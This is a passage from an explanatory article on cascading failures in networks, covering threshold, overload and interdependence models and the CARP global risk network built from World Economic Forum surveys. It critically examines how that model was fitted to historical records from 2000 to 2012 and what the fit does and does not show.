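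The bottom row of the table shows the drawback of this protection. Suppose each bank has a 1 percent chance of failing on its own each month, and every failed bank reopens by the end of the month. The ring collapses whenever any bank fails, about once every 17 months, while the fully linked network collapses only when two or more fail in the same month, about once every 57 years. Between collapses, the fully linked network survives about 39 single failures without further damage, and a regulator who had seen only those failures would probably conclude that the system was safe.

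Watts used the phrase "robust yet fragile" for systems like this, which withstand many shocks and then collapse after one that looks no different. In his large random networks, a single failure can start a cascade only by reaching *vulnerable* nodes, those that one failed neighbour is enough to bring down. With a threshold of 18 percent, these are the nodes with five neighbours or fewer. A very large cascade is possible if

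Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

where pₖ is the share of nodes with k neighbours, ρₖ is the chance that such a node is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. Divided by z, the left side is the average number of onward links open to a failure that has just travelled along one link. It plays the part of a reproduction number.

For a threshold of 18 percent, the condition holds when nodes have between about 1.02 and 5.76 neighbours on average. A failure cannot spread far below this range because the network is split into disconnected pieces, and above it too few nodes are vulnerable. Near the upper limit, almost every shock dies out at once, but the vulnerable nodes still form a connected group. A shock that reaches this group brings all of it down, and sturdier nodes then have several failed neighbours and fail as well. In a simulation with 6.14 neighbours on average, one shock in 1,000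 set off a large cascade, which took in practically the whole system. This happened slightly above the calculated limit because the simulated network was finite.

In Watts's model, unequal numbers of links make a network safer against random shocks, because the nodes that one neighbour can bring down have few links through which to pass the failure on. The effect is the opposite in the SIS model, where hubs help an infection persist. Unequal thresholds make a network in Watts's model less safe. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) shows that for some distributions of thresholds, cascades remain possible however many links the network has. Adding links is therefore a reliable way to prevent cascades only if few nodes have thresholds close to zero.

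### Overload

Power grids fail in another way, because the load on a failed line shifts to the lines that remain. Suppose three parallel lines, each with a limit of 100, carry 60 apiece. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and hold. If the same three lines had less spare capacity because they were carrying 70 apiece, losing one would push the other two to 105 each, and both would fail.

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled overload cascades by sending one unit of traffic between every pair of nodes along the shortest route. A node's load is the number of routes through it, and its capacity is its initial load plus a fixed percentage. When a node fails, traffic takes other routes and may overload the nodes along them. In networks of about 5,000 nodes with very unequal numbers of links and a 20 percent margin, removing a single node with one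 of the highest loads disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others on average. Removing a random node usually did little. Motter and Lai also called their networks robust yet fragile, but they meant resistant to accidents and vulnerable to deliberate attack.

They found a similar weakness on a map of the western United States grid, where an attack on one heavily loaded node left less than half the network connected even when every node could carry twice its normal load. The model is crude because it assumes shortest routes, which electricity doesn't follow. But its overloads, like real ones, can appear far from the original failure. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) concludes from similar simulations that looking only at the surroundings of a broken link is not enough. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*,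 make the same point about real grids, where the loss of one line changes flows throughout the network.

In one model that Dobson and colleagues describe, the size of a cascade depends heavily on the average load. The model has 1,000 components with loads spread evenly between some minimum and a limit of 1, and each failure adds 0.0004 to the load of every component. If the minimum is 0.6, the average load is 0.8 and the loads cover a range of 0.4, so on average one component is within 0.0004 of its limit. Each failure then causes about one more, which is the critical point. At an average load of 0.6, each failure causes an average of half a new one, and cascades stay small. At 0.9, each causes two, and a small initial disturbance has an 80 percent chance of bringing down all 1,000 components.

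Records of real blackouts suggest that grids run close to such a point. Dobson and colleagues report that in North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China, the probability of a blackout falls roughly as a power of its size. If failures were independent, it would fall much faster, exponentially with size, and very large blackouts would practically never happen. In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (2016), Carreras, Newman and Dobson used 22 years of records and found that in the western grid, blackouts above ten times a given size were about a tenth as common as blackouts above that size. Because costs grow at least in proportion to size, they estimated that large blackouts carried more total risk than medium ones.

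Dobson and colleagues attribute the pattern to how grids develop. Demand grows by about 2 percent a year and companies want full use of their lines, so spare capacity shrinks until a blackout prompts engineers to upgrade the parts involved. In their simulations, an upgrade that at first made blackouts rarer could eventually make large ones more frequent. They also mention a rival explanation by Stubna and Fowler, who derived a similar pattern by assuming that engineers distribute limited protective barriers optimally. The slow decline is well supported, but its cause is less certain.

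### Lost support

A node can also fail because it has lost something it can't work without. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, preprint 2009, published 2010) considers power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need electricity from the stations. Each station is paired with one computer, and a node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected part of its own network.

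Suppose both networks are very large and random, with an average of four links per node, and 40 percent of the stations fail together with their computers. According to the formulas of Buldyrev and colleagues, this cuts some of the remaining stations off from the main grid, and only 53 percent of the original number still work. The computers of the stranded stations then stop, which breaks up the computer network and leaves 43 percent working. The next two rounds leave 39 and 36 percent. For several rounds after that, each loss is only one or two percentage points, so the cascade might appear to be ending. Then the losses accelerate, and the last connected part disappears in the fifteenth round.

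If 38 percent of the stations had failed at the start instead of 40, the cascade would have stopped with 37 percent still working. The tipping point is an initial failure of 38.6 percent. A single network with the same number of links shrinks gradually and keeps a connected core until it has lost 75 percent of its nodes. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, which help a single network survive random failures, make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A hub's partner may have very few links, and when the partner is cut off, the hub fails too.

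The abrupt collapse depends on the strict assumptions that every node has exactly one partner and no backup, and that a node cut off from the main network stops completely. Neither assumption holds for a hospital with a generator or a country that can buy its gas from another supplier. The model fits tightly coupled infrastructure better than it fits economies.

### Networks that flip between two states

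None of these models includes repair, so they describe a single collapse but not what follows. In 2014 Antonio Majdandzic and colleagues combined spontaneous failure, a neighbour threshold and recovery in one model. Nodes fail on their own and recover after a fixed time. A node can also fail because too many of its neighbours have failed, and it recovers from this kind of failure separately. According to *Network Risk and Forecasting Power in Phase-Flipping Dynamical Networks* (2014), they found that a whole network can flip spontaneously between a mostly working and a mostly failed state.

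A simplified calculation shows where the two states come from. Suppose every country has ten trading partners, and a share s of countries are in crisis at any time for reasons of their own. A country with at least five partners in crisis is also in crisis because of them 70 percent of the time. If the two causes act independently and partners fail independently, the total share in crisis, x, satisfies

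x = s + (1 − s) × 0.7 × Q(x)

where Q(x) is the chance that at least five of ten partners are in crisis. With s at 10 percent, the equation has two stable solutions, x = 10 percent and x = 70 percent. Between them lies a tipping point at about 51 percent. The same countries with the same rates can therefore be mostly healthy or mostly in crisis, depending on where they started.

If s rises slowly from 10 percent, the healthier state disappears when s passes 22 percent, and the total jumps from about 31 to 76 percent. Returning s to 10 percent doesn't undo the jump, because the total stays high until s drops below about 3.6 percent. Physicists call this dependence on past conditions *hysteresis*. The SIS model with equal contacts doesn't show hysteresis, since for any given rates it settles at one level once an infection has taken hold.

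In a finite network, chance can push the share of nodes in crisis past the tipping point and later back again. Two results limit how far this flipping applies to societies. *Network Risk and Forecasting Power in Phase-Flipping Dynamical Networks* reports that it gradually disappears as recovery times become more variable, and real crises vary widely in length. *Impact of embedding on predictability of failure-recovery dynamics in networks* (2016) compared random networks with a flat grid where nodes link only to nearby nodes. The range of conditions that allow two states was about 200 times smaller on the grid, so the danger is greatest where links span long distances.

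### Proportional or sudden

The mechanisms call for different remedies, so it matters which one is at work. The most direct test compares nodes that have different numbers of failed neighbours. Suppose a researcher has monthly records of recessions and knows which countries trade with one another. The researcher takes the months when each country was not in recession, groups them by how many of its partners were, and works out how often a new recession began in each group. If recessions spread like an infection, the rate rises in equal steps, for example from 0.005 a month with no partners in recession to 0.010 with one, 0.015 with two and 0.020 with three. If partners' recessions affect a country only once three partners are in recession, the rate stays at 0.005 for none, one or two and jumps at three.

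Few months have enough trading partners in recession at once to show whether a threshold exists. If each of ten partners is in recession 8.4 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least three are in recession together in 4.5 percent of months, and at least five in fewer than one month in a thousand. A threshold of five partners could therefore go unnoticed for decades. Real recessions cluster, so such months are more common than this calculation implies, but a common cause may explain the clustering.

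Differences between nodes can also hide the jump in each node's response. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, each person switches abruptly from watching to rioting, but the share of people willing to riot rises in a straight line with the number of rioters because the thresholds are spread evenly. A researcher who pooled data on everyone would see a pattern very like that of an infection. To find the jumps, the researcher would have to follow the same people through several riots or compare people known to be alike.

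Comparing nodes with different numbers of links also helps distinguish these mechanisms. Two failed neighbours are equally dangerous to a bank with four links and a bank with 20 under an infection rule, but much more dangerous to the bank with four under Watts's rule. In an overload cascade, failures appear in distant parts of the network and depend more on spare capacity than on the number of failed neighbours. When a node fails because it has lost a support, the failure of one particular partner is decisive and the rest hardly matter.

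The sizes of past cascades are easier to collect but much less informative. Watts's model produces a power law of cascade sizes at the lower edge of its window and two separate groups, tiny cascades and enormous ones, at the upper edge. In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) also obtained both patterns from overload. Which pattern appeared depended on the lines' spare capacity, the layout of the grid and the order of failures. In one simulated grid, the largest blackouts typically took out about 40 percent of lines when all overloaded lines failed at once, but 6 percent when only the most overloaded line failed at each step, which gave the flows time to readjust.

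People adopt some behaviours only after several of their contacts have. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call this *complex contagion* and give high-risk social movements and unproven technologies as examples. People might, for instance, stand in a circle, each knowing the two nearest people on either side and joining a movement once two acquaintances have. If two neighbours join, the next person along knows both and joins too, and the movement travels all the way round. A friendship across the circle would carry a disease straight to the other side, but it gives the person there only one contact in the movement, too few for them to join. Crossing the gap takes several ties between the same two groups, which Centola and Macy call a wide bridge. They suggest that this may partly explain why social movements tend to spread between nearby places.

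The conclusion depends on how strict the threshold is. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) found that long ties speed up the spread after all when people occasionally join with fewer contacts than the threshold requires. A single early joiner at the far end of a long tie can recruit the neighbours there, much as one early rioter could fill the gap in Granovetter's crowd. A researcher who finds a jump in the data therefore also has to measure the small rate of failure below it before deciding whether long ties are dangerous. This takes a long record because those failures are rare.

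## The global risk network built from World Economic Forum surveys

For the World Economic Forum's 2013 report, more than 1,000 experts from government, business and universities assessed 50 global risks, from "Water supply crises" to "Militarization of space". Szymanski and colleagues built a network with each risk as a node and took the links from the experts' answers. They then fitted CARP, the cascading alternating renewal process, to a monthly record of which risks had happened.

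### The survey and the historical record

The experts rated how likely each risk was to happen within ten years, from 1 to 5 with half points allowed. A risk's *likelihood score* is its average rating. With so many experts, the margins of error on the scores were only 1 to 2 percent. These margins measure how precisely the survey captured expert opinion, which could still be wrong.

The experts also named the pairs of risks that they thought influenced each other most. Szymanski and colleagues linked two risks if at least one expert had named the pair. This produced 515 links out of 1,225 possible pairs, or 42 percent, and an average of 20.6 links per risk. All links count equally, however many experts named the pair. The researchers tried weighting the links by the number of experts, but this did not improve the fit.

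The links also have no direction. An expert might pair "Failure of climate change adaptation" with "Food shortage crises" because farmers who do not adapt lose their harvests. In the model, a food shortage can also cause a failure to adapt.

To build the historical record, the researchers searched news reports, academic articles, websites and Wikipedia, and marked each risk as active or inactive in every month from January 2000 to December 2012. Fifty risks over 156 months make 7,800 data points.

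### One score, three probabilities

In CARP, an inactive risk can become active spontaneously or through contagion from any active risk linked to it. An active risk can recover, independently of the other risks. Szymanski and colleagues also tested versions in which other risks affected recovery, and their best estimate of that effect was zero.

If every risk had its own rates of spontaneous activation and recovery, and every link its own strength, the researchers would have had to estimate 615 numbers from 13 years of data. They estimated three instead, and used the likelihood scores to tell the risks apart. First they converted each score L to a number p between 0 and 1:

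p = (L − 1)/4

A score of 2 becomes 0.25, a score of 3 becomes 0.5 and a score of 4 becomes 0.75. The monthly probabilities are then

- spontaneous activation: 1 − (1 − p)^α
- activation by one active neighbour: 1 − (1 − p)^β
- staying active: 1 − (1 − p)^γ

The probability of recovery is one minus the last formula, or (1 − p)^γ. α, β and γ are the same for all 50 risks. In the contagion formula, p comes from the score of the risk that might become active, so a risk with a high score is easier to activate. If m of a risk's neighbours are active, its total chance of becoming active in a given month is 1 − (1 − p)^(α + βm).

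Niu and colleagues argued in 2018 that a large group of people can often judge how likely risks are relative to one another, but is less reliable on absolute probabilities. The model therefore takes the relative likelihoods from the scores and uses the history to set their absolute level through α, β and γ.

Maximum likelihood estimation gave monthly values of α = 0.00304, β = 0.00117 and γ = 3.556. A risk with a score of 3 has a 1 − 0.5^0.00304, or 0.21 percent, chance of spontaneous activation each month. Once active, it has a 0.5^3.556, or 8.5 percent, chance of recovery each month, so it stays active for an average of 1/0.085, or about 12, months. The table gives the same calculations for three scores.

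| | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous activation, per month | 0.09% | 0.21% | 0.42% |
| Activation by each active neighbour, per month | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.16% |
| Recovery, per month | 36% | 8.5% | 0.72% |
| Average duration | 3 months | 12 months | 138 months |
| Share of time active, no active neighbours | 0.2% | 2.4% | 37% |
| Share of time active, seven active neighbours | 0.9% | 8.4% | 68% |
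| Contagion over recovery, 20.6 links | 0.02 | 0.2 | 4.6 |

Raising a risk's likelihood score from 3 to 4 doubles the rate at which it becomes active but makes it last nearly 12 times as long. High-scoring risks are active so much of the time mainly because they rarely end. The experts did not rate durations, so the long durations come from the formula's assumption that likelier risks last longer.

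This assumption suits "Severe income disparity" much better than "Cyber attacks", which also had a fairly high chance of spontaneous activation. A single attack may be over in hours. The assumption is easier to defend for a category of risk, because frequent short attacks would keep the category active. But it still rules out any risk that is both likely and brief.

The durations also rise steeply at the top of the scale. A score of 4.5 would imply an average duration of about 136 years, more than ten times the length of the historical record.

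Szymanski and colleagues published the three values per decade, as 0.365, 0.14 and 427, which are 120 times the monthly values. The choice of unit doesn't affect activation, so a risk with a score of 3 has a 22 percent chance of starting spontaneously within ten years either way. But the conversion does not work for γ. With γ = 427, a crisis would be almost certain to continue for a whole decade, whereas the monthly value gives a crisis with a score of 3 about a 1 in 40,000 chance of lasting that long. The formula for staying active therefore makes sense only in monthly steps.

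The model attributes most of the likelihood that experts assigned to a risk to contagion from other risks. A score of 3 converts to p = 0.5, but a risk with that score has only a 22 percent chance of activating spontaneously within ten years. If seven of its neighbours are active throughout, its chance of activating rises to 61 percent.

In 2017 Niu and colleagues calculated that contagion activates the average risk in the 2013 network 2.69 times as often as spontaneous activation does, which means contagion accounts for roughly three quarters of all activations. With the fitted α and β, this ratio corresponds to about seven active neighbours, so seven is a realistic number. Because the likelihood score cancels out of the ratio, the share due to contagion depends only on how many neighbours are active. Contagion almost never activates risks with very few links, such as orbital debris (three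 links) and the unforeseen consequences of nanotechnology (two).

### Which risks are active

Szymanski and colleagues simulated the fitted network a million times to find out how it behaves over long periods. Each run started with the risks that were active in January 2000 and lasted 2,200 months, the first 200 of which they discarded. On average, 13.8 of the 50 risks were active at once, and the number was between 8 and 19 about 80 percent of the time.

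The most persistent risk was "Severe income disparity", which was active 90 percent of the time. Next came "Chronic fiscal imbalances" at 68 percent, "Rising greenhouse gas emissions" at 64 percent, "Water supply crises" at 56 percent and "Failure of climate change adaptation" at 51 percent. "Global governance failure" and "Pervasive entrenched corruption" completed the top seven. In an average month, 4.3 of these seven risks were active, so on average they were active nearly three times as often as the other 43.

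The researchers called the average of 13.8 active risks the network's carrying capacity and suggested that governments might aim to reduce it. The average is a flawed target because it counts every active risk as one, regardless of the damage. Ending a food crisis would lower the average by the same amount as ending a spell of cyberattacks.

Most of the persistent risks are also slow conditions that nobody would expect to start or stop in a particular month. A model that has income disparity active 90 percent of the time describes a lasting feature of the world economy more than a recurring crisis. Szymanski and colleagues suggested that separate rules for chronic and sporadic risks might make the model more accurate.

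### How far a failure spreads

The researchers measured each risk's *contagion potential*, the average number of other risks that it would activate if it alone were active and nothing else could start spontaneously. For each neighbour this is a race between contagion and recovery. If s is the active risk's monthly chance of staying active and q its chance of activating a particular neighbour, the probability that it does so before recovering is

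sq/(1 − s + sq)

The contagion potential is the sum of this probability over all the neighbours. If the active risk has a score of 4 and the neighbour a score of 3, then s is 0.9928, q is 0.00081 and the probability is 10 percent. If the active risk has a score of 3 instead, the probability falls below 1 percent. The monthly chance of activating the neighbour is the same in both cases, but the higher-scoring risk has far more months in which to do it. With 20 neighbours of score 3, the risk with a score of 4 would activate two of them on average, compared with 0.17 for the risk with a score of 3.

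The five risks with the highest contagion potential were also the five that were active most often, with income disparity first. Cyber attacks ranked low despite being likely to activate spontaneously, and global governance failure ranked high on both. Szymanski and colleagues took this as evidence that the most frequent risks aren't always the most harmful to the rest of the system.

The network made little difference to the top of the list, however. Ranking the risks by their raw likelihood scores would have produced the same first four and replaced only the fifth, climate adaptation, with "Mismanagement of population ageing". This is largely because of the formulas, in which a high score makes a risk last longer and so gives it more time to activate others. The risks that experts rated most likely were therefore bound to rank high for contagion too. The finding about income disparity seems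 to reflect mainly how likely the experts thought it was.

The researchers then tested how long a cascade could sustain itself. They activated one risk, set every chance of spontaneous activation to zero and ran the model a million times for each starting risk, for up to 50,000 months per run. The chance that a cascade was still going fell exponentially with time, but slowly. A cascade that began with a water supply crisis, the least contagious of the five starting risks shown, had a more than 1 percent chance of lasting over 10,000 months, or more than 800 years.

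A rough estimate explains these lifetimes. The last row of the table gives the basic reproduction number for a network in which every risk has the same score and 20.6 links. The number is 0.02 at a score of 2 and 0.2 at a score of 3, so contagion would quickly die out. It passes 1 at a score of about 3.6 and reaches 4.6 at a score of 4. The real network has unequal scores and links, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a small core of high-scoring risks can keep reactivating one another while the rest switch on and off.

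In the simulations, income disparity was active for 83 percent of a cascade's lifetime and fiscal imbalances for 53 percent. Of the 15 starting risks the researchers compared, income disparity was the most likely to lead to both fiscal imbalances and rising emissions.

Even a small core can stay active for centuries. If 11 risks with a score of 4 are all linked to one another and to nothing else, and all start active, they take about 380 years on average to become inactive together. The 11 countries in the earlier SIS example took only 18 years to become free of recession, mainly because a recession there lasted ten months, while each of these risks lasts 138 months.

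Szymanski and colleagues concluded that the long lifetimes demonstrate the "profound disadvantage" of connecting global risks. This is true in the model, where no single risk could stay active for so long without the others to restart it. But the figure of eight centuries has little value as a forecast, because it depends on an average duration almost as long as the 13-year record behind it and assumes that nothing about the world changes in the meantime.

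### CARP as an epidemic model

In 2018 Niu and colleagues compared CARP with the SIS model. They agreed that the two are similar, since risks can be treated as a population whose members activate one another, but argued that CARP is more complex. In CARP a risk can become active on its own or through contact with an active neighbour, and the historical record doesn't show which happened, so CARP is harder to fit. They also pointed out that the list of global risks and their probabilities change over time.

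The point about contact distinguishes CARP only from the plain SIS model, because the ε-SIS model also has spontaneous infection. Anyone who fits ε-SIS to data has the same difficulty with hidden causes. CARP's probabilities are fixed within each fit, and they change over time only because the researchers refit the model to later surveys. An epidemiologist could do the same with SIS.

CARP in its two-state form is therefore close to an ε-SIS model with monthly steps and separate rates for each node. A risk with a score of 4 activates spontaneously at a rate of 0.0042 a month, each active neighbour activates it at a rate of 0.0016, and it recovers at a rate of about 0.0072. The main novelty is the formula that derives all three rates from a single survey score. CARP can also have more states than SIS, as in the simulated house fires of Lin and colleagues, but the global risk network uses only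 two.

Like the SIS model, the CARP model of the global risk network has no threshold cascades. Szymanski and colleagues also found that the equations for its average behaviour have only one stable solution. However bad a crisis becomes, the number of active risks drifts back to about 14, and the network can't settle into a second, worse state. The model therefore can't show whether the world has such a state, because its form rules one out regardless of the data.

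The mean-field approximation gives an average of 13.94 active risks, close to the 13.79 in the simulations. A small excess is expected because the approximation ignores the bunching of active risks.

### From 2013 to 2017

In 2017 Niu and colleagues, from the same group, refitted the model to the 30 risks in that year's Forum report and extended the historical record to August 2017. The new network was smaller but denser, with 275 links joining 63 percent of all possible pairs, and at most two steps separated any two risks.

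Crises are more frequent and much shorter in the 2017 model. The fitted monthly values of α and β rose to 0.00528 and 0.00303, while that of γ fell to 2.50. With these values, a risk with a score of 4 becomes active spontaneously once every 11 years on average instead of every 20, and stays active for 32 months instead of 138. The rough estimate of its reproduction number, with the new average of 18.3 links, falls from 4.6 to about 2.5.

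Much of this change may come from differences in the list of risks rather than from changes in the world. The 2013 list contained many chronic conditions, and most of its risks stayed active or inactive for long periods. By 2017 the Forum had dropped or merged several of these, and many of the remaining risks switched on and off. A model fitted to a list with more event-like risks should have shorter durations even if nothing else has changed.

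The fuller study by Niu and colleagues in 2018 covered every year from 2013 to 2017. For each year, they calculated the steady state, the share of time each risk would eventually be active if that year's scores, links and probabilities stayed fixed. They used the steady state rather than the current state of the world because it accentuates the differences between years.

Economic risks fell most clearly, which the researchers attributed to the recovery from the 2008 crisis. The long-run activity of fiscal crises dropped sharply from 2014, and unemployment peaked that year. State collapse, large terrorist attacks, illicit trade and involuntary migration became more active. Extreme weather and natural disasters also became more active, while man-made environmental risks declined. Technological risks rose gradually from a low level, apart from a jump in 2014 that may have been due to Edward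 Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance.

These results agree well with the news of the period, which is not very surprising because the experts who supplied the scores had been reading the same news. For instance, the steady-state activity of involuntary migration rose steeply in the 2016 network, after more than 50,000 refugees a month had arrived in the European Union in 2015. The experts' scores and the historical record both reflect the migration crisis, which was evident without a model.

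Niu and colleagues also estimated how strongly each kind of risk affects the others. They set one risk's likelihood score to its minimum, so that it could never become active, and measured how much less often contagion activated each of the other risks. In 2013 economic risks had the most influence. By 2017 they had lost much of it, and geopolitical and societal risks had become more influential. Technological risks had the least influence throughout, though their influence was growing.

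In the earlier 2017 paper, Niu and colleagues found that disabling a risk always affected its direct neighbours most. They also simulated activating a single risk. The effect on its neighbours began at once and then faded, while the effect on risks two links away peaked after about 20 months.

The researchers described the method as a way to distinguish causes from correlations. It does this only within the model, where disabling a risk removes its effect on its neighbours. They assumed an effect along every link because at least one expert had reported it, and simulations cannot show whether the expert was right.

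Comparing years is also difficult because the number of links depends heavily on the survey. The networks of 2013, 2015 and 2017 were dense, while those of 2014 and 2016 were sparse, with risks mostly affecting others in their own category. The real connections between global risks probably don't strengthen and weaken every other year, so the pattern seems more likely to come from differences in how the experts answered.

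Income disparity is the clearest example of how trends in these lists can mislead. It was the most contagious and most persistent risk in the original study, but the Forum listed it only in 2013 and 2014. Niu and colleagues attributed its disappearance to the world economy's recovery, although a recovery does not necessarily make incomes more equal.

### Choosing which risks to control

During the COVID-19 pandemic, part of the group used the 2017 network to study which risks a government should try to suppress. In *Heuristic assessment of the economic effects of pandemic control*, Niu, Brissette and colleagues (2020) kept "Rapid and massive spread of infectious diseases" permanently active and chose seven other risks to represent the policies governments had adopted: deflation, unemployment, the collapse of large financial institutions, badly planned cities, severe social unrest, and breakdowns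 of governance at the national level and at the global level.

The researchers then borrowed a method from control engineering that can, for example, steer a machine back to a desired position while keeping the total of deviation and steering effort as low as possible. Here the desired position was a world with no active risks. Each month's contribution to the total was the sum of the squares of every risk's level of activity and of the effort applied to each of the seven controlled risks. To make the calculation possible, they replaced the on-off risks with their probabilities of being active and treated the effects of small changes as proportional to those changes.

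For comparison, Niu and colleagues calculated the cost of controlling 767 random sets of seven risks. The COVID-19 set had a lower cost than the average random set by a fair margin, but many random sets had an even lower cost. They concluded that the policy decisions had been reasonable but not optimal.

The calculation doesn't fully support that conclusion. The study weighted every risk equally, so a month of deflation counted as much as a month of failed global governance, and it assumed that countering either took the same effort. The researchers acknowledged that both the harm and the effort would vary in reality, and that the result mainly reflects how well placed the seven risks are in the network. They recommended the method for comparing sets of risks, not for designing policies. The calculation doesn't include lockdowns, school closures or stimulus payments themselves, and choosing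 seven risks to represent them was a judgement. An equally sensible choice could have ranked higher or lower.

In another experiment in the same study, the researchers controlled sets of 12 risks. Sets with more of the highly active risks required more control effort but had a lower total cost, because the effort prevented more activity elsewhere. This held both while the researchers were driving the network to inactivity and while they were keeping it there. The result supports tackling persistent problems first, at least if contagion between risks is as strong as the model assumes.

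### The survey in 2026

The 2020 study still used the 2017 network, and it is unclear whether anyone has refitted the model to a later survey. Doing so would require changing the method, because the Forum now asks different questions.

The survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025 and used 1,302 responses. Respondents rated the severity of each of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over the next two years and the next ten, but did not rate likelihood. Severity can't replace likelihood in the CARP formulas, since a nuclear accident might be both very severe and very unlikely.

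One question did concern likelihood, with respondents choosing the single risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Eighteen percent chose geoeconomic confrontation, which includes sanctions and tariffs, and 14 percent chose armed conflict involving states. These figures are vote shares rather than probabilities, since a risk that every respondent considered second most likely would get zero.

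The new question about links suits a spreading model much better than the old one did. The survey showed each respondent ten randomly chosen risks and asked for up to five other risks that each one was likely to trigger, so the answers have a direction. Of the 934 people who answered, roughly 280 saw each risk. A modeller could draw a link only if a certain share of these people agreed on it, whereas Szymanski and colleagues had needed only one expert. The World Economic Forum's own map leaves out connections that fewer than 25 percent of respondents identified.

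Inequality is back on the list and is the most interconnected risk for the second year running, closely followed by economic downturn. This ranking adds up connections in both directions, so a risk can come first by causing many others, resulting from many others, or both. A modeller could use the directed answers to separate a risk's causes from its effects, which was not possible with the symmetric links of 2013.

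To refit the model, modellers would still need new likelihood estimates and at least eight more years of historical data, and they would have to decide when each redefined risk was active. Some of the new categories would make refitting difficult. "State-based armed conflict", for example, now covers wars between states, civil wars, coups and terrorism. At least one of these has probably been under way somewhere in every month since 2000, and if a risk never stops, modellers have no recoveries from which to estimate how long it lasts.

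## What the global risk network's fit to history shows

Szymanski and colleagues showed that the global risk network fits the monthly record of 2000 to 2012 better than simpler models do. They compared the models by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole record. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit. Their network model uses the experts' likelihood scores and the links between risks. A *disconnected model* keeps the scores but drops the links, so risks activate only spontaneously. A *uniform model* uses no expert data and gives all 50 risks the same rates.

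| Model | Numbers fitted | Log-likelihood | Average probability per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network (scores and links) | 3 | −415.6 | 94.78% |
| Disconnected (scores only) | 2 | −420.1 | 94.72% |
| Uniform (neither) | 3 | −437.1 | 94.52% |

The last column converts each log-likelihood into an average probability per step, over the 7,750 steps in the record (50 risks over 155 month-to-month transitions). This probability is high for all three models because most risks don't change from one month to the next, and any model with slow rates predicts that. The models can differ only on the rare changes. If about 40 risks were inactive at a time, with scores near 3, the disconnected model's fitted rate implies only about 30 activations in 13 years.

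### What the links add

An extra fitted number always improves the fit a little. To check whether β, the strength of contagion, improves it by more than chance would, the usual test doubles the difference in log-likelihood, which gives 2 × (420.1 − 415.6) = 9.0. If β had no effect, a value this high would occur about 3 times in 1,000, so Szymanski and colleagues had good grounds for calling the improvement significant at the 1 percent level. Risks became active more often when more of their neighbours were already active, but the test can't show that the neighbours caused this.

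In 2018 Niu and colleagues wrote that the model had outperformed 60 alternatives. The alternatives they describe remove the links, ignore the scores, weight the links by the number of experts who named them, or combine these changes. None includes a shared shock, such as a world recession, that raises the rates of many risks in the same months. A shared shock is the most obvious alternative explanation to contagion, and a model that included one might have fitted just as well.

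Trying many models also makes a good result weaker evidence. If 20 of the 60 models had used useless links, each set drawn independently, the chance that at least one would reach 9.0 by luck would be about 5 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because similar models tend to succeed or fail together.

The historical record supports the experts' view of which risks are likely far more strongly than their view of which risks affect each other. Replacing uniform rates with rates based on the experts' scores raises the log-likelihood by 17.0, even though the disconnected model has one fewer fitted parameter. Adding the experts' links between risks raises it by another 4.5.

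Szymanski and colleagues tested whether errors in the scores mattered by refitting the model ten times, each time moving every score at random by up to one standard deviation. The fitted parameters changed by at most 1.4 percent and the average number of active risks by at most 3 percent. The log-likelihood stayed within 1 percent, which the researchers considered small next to the differences between models. But 1 percent of 415.6 is 4.2, almost as much as the 4.5 that the links add. The links would keep their advantage if the noise shifted the fit of both models in the same direction, which it may do. Showing this would have required refitting the disconnected model to the same noisy scores.

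They did not add noise to the links, which are the weaker part of the data because a single expert's opinion could create one. Weighting the links by the number of experts behind them did not improve the fit, and Niu and colleagues later described the unweighted version as significantly better. This is surprising if the links are channels of contagion, because more trouble should spread between two risks that many experts linked than between two that only one did.

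Perhaps 30 or so activations are too few to reveal the difference. It is also possible that β measures a general tendency for risks to become active when many others already are, rather than the effect of the experts' links. In such a dense network, a risk's number of active neighbours rises and falls with the total number of active risks. A simple check would be to shuffle the links at random, keeping each risk's number of links the same, and refit the model. If the shuffled networks fitted about as well, the experts' choice of which risks to link would not have improved the fit.

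### How much contagion the record implies

When Szymanski and colleagues removed the links, the best-fitting value of α, which sets the rate of spontaneous activation, rose from 0.365 to 0.91 per decade. The higher rate makes up for the activations that come from contagion in the network model. A risk with a score of 3 has a 22 percent chance of activating spontaneously within ten years in the network model and a 47 percent chance in the disconnected one.

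Both models have to account for the same activations, so comparing these values gives the share of activations due to contagion in the network model. With β at 0.14 per decade, an inactive risk must have had an average of (0.91 − 0.365)/0.14, or 3.9, active neighbours. Contagion then caused 0.545/0.91, or 60 percent, of the activations. The figure of three-quarters that Niu and colleagues calculated in 2017 is for the model's long-run future, in which more risks are active at once than in the record.

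The 60 percent estimate for contagion's share of activations is very uncertain. A test statistic of 9.0 means that β is about three standard errors from zero, since the square root of 9 is 3. The usual 95 percent range is about 0.05 to 0.23 for β, and about a fifth to nearly all for contagion's share. These ranges allow only for chance and assume that the model is otherwise correct.

If α is exactly 1 and there are no links, a risk's chance of activating within ten years equals its rescaled score, so a score of 3 means 50 percent. This version fitted almost as well as α = 0.91, and Szymanski and colleagues concluded that the experts' average scores were excellent estimates of ten-year probabilities. They added that any mistake in the scores or the historical record would have spoiled such a simple relationship.

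With only about 30 activations, α could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2, which for a score of 3 means a ten-year chance between 34 and 57 percent. A mistake in the record could also push α towards 1 as easily as away from it, because a looser definition of an active risk produces more activations and a higher α. More importantly, the experts were rating the ten years after the survey, while the record covers the 13 years before it, and they knew which crises had just happened. The agreement therefore shows that they scored the risks consistently with the recent past, which is much easier than forecasting.

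### How the scores determine the rankings

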